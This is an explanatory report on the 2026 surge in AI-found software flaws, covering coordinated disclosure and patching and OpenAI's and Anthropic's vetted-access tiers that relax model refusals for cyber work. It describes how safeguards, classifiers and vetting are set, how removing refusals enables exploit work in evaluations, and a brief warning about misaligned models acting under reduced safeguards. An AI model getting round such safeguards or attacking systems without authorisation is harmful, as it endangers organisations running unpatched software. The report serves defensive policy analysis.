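# Controlled Access, Coordinated Disclosure and Faster Patching as Responses to AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities

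## How a software flaw is found, fixed and removed, and what AI changed

Some mistakes in computer programs let an outsider do things on a machine that its owner does not allow. Software companies, researchers and volunteers have looked for these flaws for decades to repair them, while criminals and spies have looked for them to exploit them. In 2026, AI models began to find flaws faster than people could check them and write and install repairs.

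Three responses are under way. AI companies limit the models that are best at finding flaws to users they have vetted. People who find flaws report them privately to the software's maker before telling the public, a practice that is much older than AI but now involves far more reports. AI companies, banks and others are also funding faster repairs. Each response applies to a different stage between the discovery of a flaw and the point when the last affected machine is safe.

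### The basic terms

A home Wi-Fi router's settings page may ask for a password, while a programming mistake lets anyone on the network change the settings without one. That mistake is a *vulnerability*. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, stated or implied. The implied policy here is that only the owner changes the settings. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a vulnerability can exist for years without one.

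A *patch* is a change to the router's software that removes the vulnerability. Until a patch exists, the flaw is a *zero-day*, whether or not the manufacturer knows about it. Once the flaw is public, it normally gets a *CVE*, an entry with its own number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number lets the manufacturer, the router's owner and a government agency be sure they mean the same flaw.

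The manufacturer probably did not write all of the router's software. The part that displays the settings page may come from an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may read and reuse. The person who looks after that library is its *maintainer*, often an unpaid volunteer. If the router is old enough, its software may be *end-of-life*, meaning that it still runs but the manufacturer no longer issues patches for its flaws.

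### Six steps from discovery to a repaired machine

Removing a software flaw involves discovering it, triaging it, reporting it privately, and then writing, releasing and installing a patch. Who does the work depends on whether a company sells the software or volunteers maintain it.

| Step | Commercial product | Open-source library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | The company's own security staff, or outside researchers | Maintainers, outside researchers, or companies that use the library |
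| Triage | The finder, then the company's security team | The finder, then the maintainers |
| Private report | An outside finder writes to the company; staff who find a flaw just pass it on | The finder writes to the maintainers, sometimes through a coordinator |
| Writing the patch | The company's engineers | Maintainers and other contributors, often unpaid |
| Release | The company publishes an update and a notice | Maintainers publish a new version; makers of products that contain the library then update those |
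| Installation | Customers, their IT departments, or an automatic update | Everyone who runs the library or a product that contains it |

Triage means checking whether a suspected flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding what to fix first. CERT/CC places it after the report, since the software's maker has to check whatever arrives, but a careful finder also checks before reporting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's search for flaws in widely used software, describes a thorough check of this kind. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and then looks for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to rank the report against their other work. Many reports fail at this stage because they describe the problem too vaguely to reproduce, or describe one that the maintainers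 already know about.

The private report gives the maker time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The maker also tests the patch, because a careless one can break the software. Sometimes the maker can offer only a workaround at first, such as switching off the affected feature.

The maker publishes the patch with a description of the flaw, ideally with the CVE number already assigned. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisation behind the catalogue authorises software makers, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams to assign numbers, and the body whose remit fits best, usually the maker, gets the first chance to assign one.

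The people who find and fix a flaw have less control over installation than over any other step. A maintainer can publish a patch that works and still not know a year later how many machines are running the old version.

A company that finds a flaw in its own code can move through the middle of this sequence quickly, because the people who find, report and fix the flaw all work for it. Anthropic said this was a large part of why business customers of its scanning tool patched faster than the open-source projects to which it reported flaws. The open-source fixes usually had to wait for volunteers.

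### One usable flaw against every machine

An attacker needs only one vulnerability that works on one machine worth entering, while the defenders of that machine need all six steps to succeed for each serious flaw in its software. An organisation also has to repeat the last step on every computer it owns. If it has 10,000 computers and patches 99% of them, 100 are still vulnerable.

The steps also happen one after another, so speeding up the first does little by itself. If a maintainer can handle four reports a week and ten arrive each week, the backlog grows by six a week, however good the reports are.

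Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports a case from Google's threat analysts in which an AI agent run by the firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. The analysts saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Publication therefore put organisations at greater risk until they installed the patch. The analysts suspect that attackers now use AI to compare old and new versions of a program, which would further shorten the time between disclosure and attack.

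Flaws in shared libraries take more work to remove. Software companies build products from components that other people wrote, so a flaw in a popular component affects every product that includes it in a vulnerable form. Anthropic found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. After such a library is patched, each manufacturer still has to adopt the new version, test it with its own product and release an update, which the owners then have to install.

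Many owners do not know that they have the component. The standard example is log4j, a logging library with a severe flaw that became public in 2021. Dontje (2026) recalls in *There's only so much code* that nearly every organisation had log4j somewhere, but the scans they used to list their software did not show it. Defenders had to find out whether they were running it before they could protect their systems.

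### April to November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is markedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 50 partners through an access programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. By 22 May the company was reporting that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws AI found, rather than discovering them, now limited progress in software security. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

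The effect soon showed in Microsoft's monthly security release, known as Patch Tuesday. Before June, the release covered about 100 vulnerabilities a month on average, according to Dontje's count for Talos, Cisco's security research unit. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports 622 in July, a record at the time. Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

In October, critical flaws also emerged in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Hendrix and Faler cite a report in The Register that on 13 November the number of CVEs published during the year passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. The following week, a serious flaw came to light in Java, a language that most large American companies use. Around the same time, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency all suffered outages. Hendrix and Faler take these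 outages as a hint that hurried patching was itself breaking systems.

The number of new CVEs was already rising before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and it rose faster afterwards. *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026), from the security vendor Trend Micro, puts the total at roughly 40,000 for 2024 and a then-record 48,185 for 2025, or about 4,000 a month in 2025. Google's analysts counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig. Forecasts were too low. In the middle of the year, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 66,000 CVEs for the whole of 2026, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had counted more than 67,000 by late September. Experts were then projecting 96,000 by the end of December, and the CVE catalogue had passed that figure by 13 November.

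Experts disagree about whether the flood will last. Talos expects it to subside, arguing that the models are finding familiar kinds of flaw in a finite supply of decades-old code. It cites the precedent of format string flaws, which emerged as a new class in 2000. Discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in early November that the wave of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Within a week, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, warned that the real wave was still a few months off and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

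The Talos argument is sound if the types of flaw and the level of skill at finding them stay the same. It is weaker if each new model can find flaws that its predecessor missed in the same code. The format string precedent does not show whether this will happen, because it involves only one type of mistake.

### Why the count measures discovery

A CVE number marks the moment when a flaw becomes public. The flaw may have been in the code for twenty years, and publication makes more people aware of it without making the software any more defective. If a patch comes out at the same time and people install it, software can become safer even as the number of CVEs rises.

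The CVE count also depends on record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, attributes part of the growth to an increase in the number of organisations that can issue CVE numbers. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that issuing bodies have been clearing old backlogs and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

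The catalogue undercounts in other respects. It leaves out flaws that remain secret, including any that attackers have found and kept to themselves. The rules of the CVE Program also allow only one number for a flaw in code that many products share, so a flaw in a library on billions of devices adds one to the total, just as a flaw in an obscure plug-in does.

New CVEs are less severe on average than older ones. Trend Micro reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same.

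Evidence of attacks is a better guide to danger than the number of published vulnerabilities, and it shows a smaller rise. CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws it has confirmed attackers are using. Rosendahl (2026) reported in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that, at the end of September, published CVEs were up 105% on the year before, while additions to CISA's catalogue were up 37%, after a rise of 30% the previous year. By Talos's count, attackers had used three of the 975 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in its October release.

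Other tallies also rose, though by different amounts. Google's analysts counted 141 newly disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The research firm VulnCheck found hardly any change in quick exploitation, according to The Next Web. Attackers were using roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

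The rise in exploitation still matters. CISA adds a flaw to its list only when it has evidence of an attack, so the list lags behind events and may still gain some of the autumn's disclosures. By 27 November the list had grown by 324 entries in 2026, against 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). That is a 45% increase, somewhat more than the September figure. The list also counts distinct flaws, not break-ins, as Hinton points out, and attackers reuse a flaw that works on one victim after another. The number of victims can therefore grow even if the list stays flat.

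Rosendahl found that about a third of the flaws on the exploited list date from 2025 or earlier, and he takes this as a sign that organisations have not installed patches. If he is right, much of the danger lies in the sixth step, installing patches, which AI discovery does not speed up.

Controlled access acts on the first step. An AI company decides who may use the strongest models for finding flaws, and so tries to give defenders a head start over attackers. Coordinated disclosure governs the private report and the release, which determines who knows of a flaw and when. Investment can pay for people and tools to triage reports, write patches and install them, the steps where queues now form. It can do little for the old router, because the manufacturer will not provide a patch and the owner has to replace the router or shield it some other way.

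## How controlled access to cyber-capable models works

A maintainer who has just patched a library may want a working exploit for the old flaw to check that the patch stops it. A criminal may want the same exploit to break into machines that still run the old version, and can ask an AI model for it in the same words. If the model has only the request to go on, it can't tell the two apart and must either help both or refuse both.

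OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be about to write a patch, or may have copied the code from a company they want to attack. OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made honest work harder. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

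Controlled access takes into consideration who sent a request, which the request itself does not show. The AI company checks a person or organisation in advance and then relaxes the model's refusals for their account, while everyone else keeps the ordinary safeguards.

### Differential access

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for *differential access*, which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that they help defence more than attack. It described three increasingly strict approaches. Developers can promote access to low-risk capabilities by making them easy to get and encouraging defenders to adopt them, manage access to riskier ones by limiting who may use them, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions. The institute wanted defenders to have priority even under the strictest approach.

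A developer can use all of these approaches on a single model because each one applies to specific capabilities. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code or look for flaws in their own source code, but it blocks exploit development until it has vetted the user.

AI companies enforce these lines in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run a separate automated screen, called a classifier, that checks what users ask and what the model produces and blocks anything that looks like an attack. A company can loosen the classifier for one account without changing it for the others. Changing what the model itself refuses generally takes more training, which is why OpenAI has released a series of models with "Cyber" in their names.

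### OpenAI's levels, from February to December 2026

OpenAI opened a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check to get fewer refusals. Researchers and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. OpenAI still forbade them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

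On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also help to reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means examining software in the form that a machine runs, without the source code. Defenders often need this because a company that finds malware on a server rarely has its source code.

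OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It was not yet offering the model to US government agencies for their own use, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI did give it to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, the two governments' AI testing bodies, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

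By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how the models respond at each level, such as when a user asks for a working exploit of an already public vulnerability to check that a patch works.

- With the ordinary GPT-5.5, the screen may flag the conversation. If it does not, the model declines to write the exploit and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether the installed version is affected.
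- A vetted user of the same model, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, gets the exploit together with a deliberately vulnerable test program to run it on. If the user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live machine at a named address, it declines and suggests ways to check systems that the user owns.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group of defenders of critical infrastructure, carries out the live test as well.

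OpenAI depends most on its vetting in live tests, because an address does not show whether the user has permission to attack the machine behind it. The company has to rely on what it learned about the user beforehand, the user's legal promise to test only authorised systems, and monitoring afterwards. It told vetted users that its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment, attempts to stay hidden inside a system, and the exploitation of other people's systems.

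At that stage, the restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was hardly more capable than the general model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. The company recommended that most defenders use the general model with Trusted Access.

#### Blue and Red

In August OpenAI reorganised the levels into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, without the automated screen. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them.

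OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber frequently refused requests.

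Blue barely changed the result because it removes only the outer screen. GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused these requests, as OpenAI had trained it to. The test left out the everyday work Blue is meant for, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in, so the figures do not show that Blue is useless. They also measure willingness to comply more than skill. On one test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. It did better on some other tests, including one of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

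OpenAI was therefore already selling the general public a model with much of this skill, so the safeguards on that model mattered as much as the vetting of users for the restricted one.

#### GPT-6 Cyber and the current rules

OpenAI's next release, on 5 November, was a model that the company says it trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within limits set by researchers (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities Critical under its own risk framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Only a small number of approved customers got it at first. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes this to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI plans to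 extend access to all Red customers.

Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, every organisation admitted to Red is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but for now GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval. The relaxed settings are off by default, and the owner of the company's workspace has to turn them on.

Blue approval gives users less on the newest general models than it did on earlier ones. According to OpenAI, Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol get the standard safeguards, and only Red approval reduces refusals on those models. A security team that found Blue sufficient in August may therefore have to apply for Red to get the same freedom with a stronger model.

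OpenAI checks the identity of individuals who apply for access, but it may review a large company as a whole instead of checking each employee. It asks organisations about their security work and how they want to use the model. It also considers whether admitting an applicant would strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a large contract does not guarantee access to the specialised models.

#### Stolen accounts and missing records

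Vetting a user achieves little if someone else can take over the account. From 1 June, OpenAI therefore required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which resists phishing (luring someone into typing their password on a fake site). Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had equivalent protection. From 1 September, OpenAI also required a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in, for every individual Daybreak account. Organisations in Red must make staff log in through a single company-controlled system. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from network addresses the customer has listed.

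Monitoring is harder, because some customers do not want OpenAI to keep any record of what they send. Under zero data retention, an AI company does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers. Security teams have good reason to want this, since their requests may contain private code or details of unpatched flaws. But without records, the company is much less likely to notice misuse or work out later what happened.

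OpenAI warned in April that access to its permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know little about the user or the purpose. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention by default. GPT-6 Cyber customers who have zero data retention must generally also use a separate OpenAI arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

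A vetted user with good intentions can still lose control of the model. OpenAI noted in August that reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It advised customers to run security work in isolated environments, state which systems the model may access, and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model carries them out.

### Anthropic's closed group

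At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. When it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named eleven outside launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The rest of the group consisted of more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

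The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software and open-source code, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In return, partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

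In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. They included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had largely lacked, and suppliers whose code many other organisations use. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

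This selection method gave the model to those who could protect the most people with a single repair, but it left out almost everyone else, including small security firms and most maintainers. Anthropic acknowledged this and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### The Cyber Verification Program

People outside the group could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had promised in April for security professionals whose work would trigger the new safeguards on its ordinary models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories of activity that the company was blocking by July. Approved users could have blocks removed for *high-risk dual use*, which covered things that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. They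 could not use the program to lift blocks on *prohibited use*, which covered activities with almost no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

The programme was free, and Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. It covered the Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos remained available through Glasswing. The company expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and provided an appeal form.

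### Three tiers since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes under the name Cyber Verification Program. Individuals with no connection to a Glasswing partner could now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work, and that defenders need a way past those blocks. All three new tiers include the most capable Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in what the safeguards allow.

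*Defense Access* is for people who investigate break-ins, analyse malware, or check whether reported flaws are real. Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can all apply. Under the early December terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

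*Red Team Access* adds exploit development and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). It is open only to organisations, each with up to 75 approved users. A company that tests its own systems must confirm that someone with authority over them approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm needs proof of its standing, such as a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw, or a recognised testing accreditation. Smaller firms can instead show a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* that even in this tier, the safeguards still block actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption.

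*Specialized Access* has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reserves it for teams authorised to carry out test attacks on critical systems, such as aircraft operating systems, power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Applicants must show that they are allowed to test such systems and explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The limit is 25 users. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

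Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Account security rules get stricter with each tier. Defense Access currently requires a login step besides the password, and the keys that programs use to reach the model must expire within seven days. From 15 December it will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting such keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

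Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model plans and carries out a multistage cyber operation. The model tried each challenge five times. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards stopped none and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

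The biggest difference is therefore between Defense Access and Red Team Access. Users with Defense Access still run into blocks on most attempts at a full attack. The blocks had no effect on these ten challenges under Red Team Access, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse there. The benchmark does not measure how often Defense Access interrupts the legitimate work it is meant to allow, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

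Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants records, so it requires members of the programme to let it retain their data. By default, a person may review what the automated systems flag. Organisations that already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a service that will let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control.

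Anthropic explains why it might reject an applicant in more detail than OpenAI does. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

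Both companies try to stop approved users from sharing access. OpenAI does not let customers resell access or build its models into products for outsiders. Anthropic lets an approved security firm apply to use the model on clients' behalf if the firm's own staff operate it and the clients see only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products in which the customer cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

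### Wide and narrow admission

No comparable scheme from Google or another large developer has taken the same published, tiered form, so the comparison is between these two.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number admitted | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, under the April expansion; a small group at first for GPT-6 Cyber | About 50 organisations in April and about 150 more in June; since October, anyone who qualifies for Defense Access |
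| Basis of trust | Identity, account security and intended use; further approval for Red and for GPT-6 Cyber | At first, the importance of a partner's software; now identity, account security and, in the higher tiers, proof of authorised testing work |
| What the company monitors | Customers' use of the models, with extra conditions where it keeps no records | Retained data, with human review of automated flags; some organisations are exempt from retention |
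| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic, together with the US government for Specialized Access |

OpenAI says it admits users widely because no company should choose who gets to defend themselves. In April it said it wanted clear criteria and increasingly automatic checks, so that small organisations could qualify as well as large ones. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also argued in February that other developers would soon offer capable models, some with weights that anyone can download. If that is right, making defenders wait for access delays their work without stopping attackers, who will find another model.

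Anthropic also expected others to catch up, but it wanted the most important software repaired first. In June it estimated that many companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. It held back a general release because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to avoid blocking legitimate work.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. In April, OpenAI was loosening the refusals of a model the public could already use, so each new user added a limited risk. Anthropic was deciding who could use an unreleased model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI also began with a small group when it had a model it rated Critical, and Anthropic opened its programme to individuals once it had tiers that could block most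 attacks while allowing defensive work.

The two companies still differ in how they plan to handle many applicants. OpenAI wants to automate more of the decision, which makes wide admission practical but means fewer people look closely at each case. Anthropic asks for more evidence in its higher tiers, which takes time. In early December, its reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because so many organisations had applied.

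## What controlled access achieves and where it falls short

The argument for giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners has three steps:

1. Vetted defenders get a capable model some months before attackers get a comparable one.
2. In that time, the defenders find and repair the flaws that could do the most damage.
3. When attackers do get such a model, fewer serious flaws are left, and breaking in is harder than it would have been.

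The argument for controlled access fails if the head start is too short for the repairs, if defenders use it to fix the wrong flaws, or if attackers can already do most of what they want with other models.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose attackers get a comparable model L months after defenders do. If defenders find a flaw on their first day with the model, they have L months to check, report and patch it, and to install the patch on every machine. If all this takes longer, attackers can find the same flaw while some machines are still vulnerable. If defenders find a flaw t months into the head start, they have only L − t months left, so if they need D months to remove it, they finish in time only if t + D is less than L.

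A serious flaw in an open-source library can affect the products that manufacturers build with it. Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The company follows the industry convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details, so users have time to update.

| Step | Days | Where the number comes from |
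| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking and reporting the flaw | 14 | Assumed |
| Writing the patch | 14 | Anthropic's average |
| Manufacturers adopt, test and release the new version | 60 | Assumed |
| Owners install it | 45 | The usual wait before publication; that every owner finishes within it is assumed |
| Total | 133 | |

A head start of seven months (213 days) leaves enough time to patch any such flaw that defenders find in the first 80 days. Four months (122 days) is 11 days too short even for a flaw found on the first day. A program that goes straight from its maker to its users skips the 60 days for manufacturers, which cuts the total from 133 days to 73. Four months is then enough for flaws that defenders find in the first 49 days.

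Work that misses the deadline can still protect some owners. In the library example, the repaired product is available on day 88, so an owner who installs it that day is safe even with the four-month head start.

The two-week average is probably too optimistic because it presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows. If a patch took the full 90 days from discovery, the library flaw would need 195 days, and a seven-month head start would cover only the flaws found in its first 18 days.

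### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks later.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts inside a small company network and has to take it over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, which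 test single skills, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 now finished it in three. The newer version also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the difference on The Last Ones could be luck. The industrial result is better evidence that Anthropic still had a lead, though a much smaller one than it had forecast.

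A rival model ends defenders' head start only if attackers can use it for attacks. AISI's scores show what a model can do when it does not refuse requests, but OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. The length of the head start after April therefore depended partly on how well those safeguards prevented misuse.

#### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private machine and remove its refusals. The company can't monitor those users, ban them or recall the model.

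In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines several cyber benchmarks and estimated a gap of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

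Neither estimate settled whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos, which was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on some fifteen cyber benchmarks. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. That month, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in a UK–US study, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

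Moonshot released an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the upgrade performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
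| --- | --- | --- |
| Small company network with baseline protections, attacked from inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacked from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, though the best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy, a well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

On the harder version, Kimi's successful run cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to bypass any safeguards. Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but the model could still carry out these attacks.

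Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and six and a half months after Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the Preview was, defenders had roughly seven months before a comparable model was free to download. That is the longer head start in the worked example, so it would have been enough for library flaws that defenders found and reported early.

Seven months is still a rough figure for L, because AISI's simulations test whether a model can break into a network and move through it, not whether it can find unknown flaws in a large body of source code. The December comparison also left out exploit building. The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

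The restricted models have also improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into the well-secured network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model in August, had failed every time. Defenders therefore get a new head start with each stronger model. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to reach today's level during 2027, so defenders will have to repeat the work against attackers with better tools.

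### What defenders did with the time

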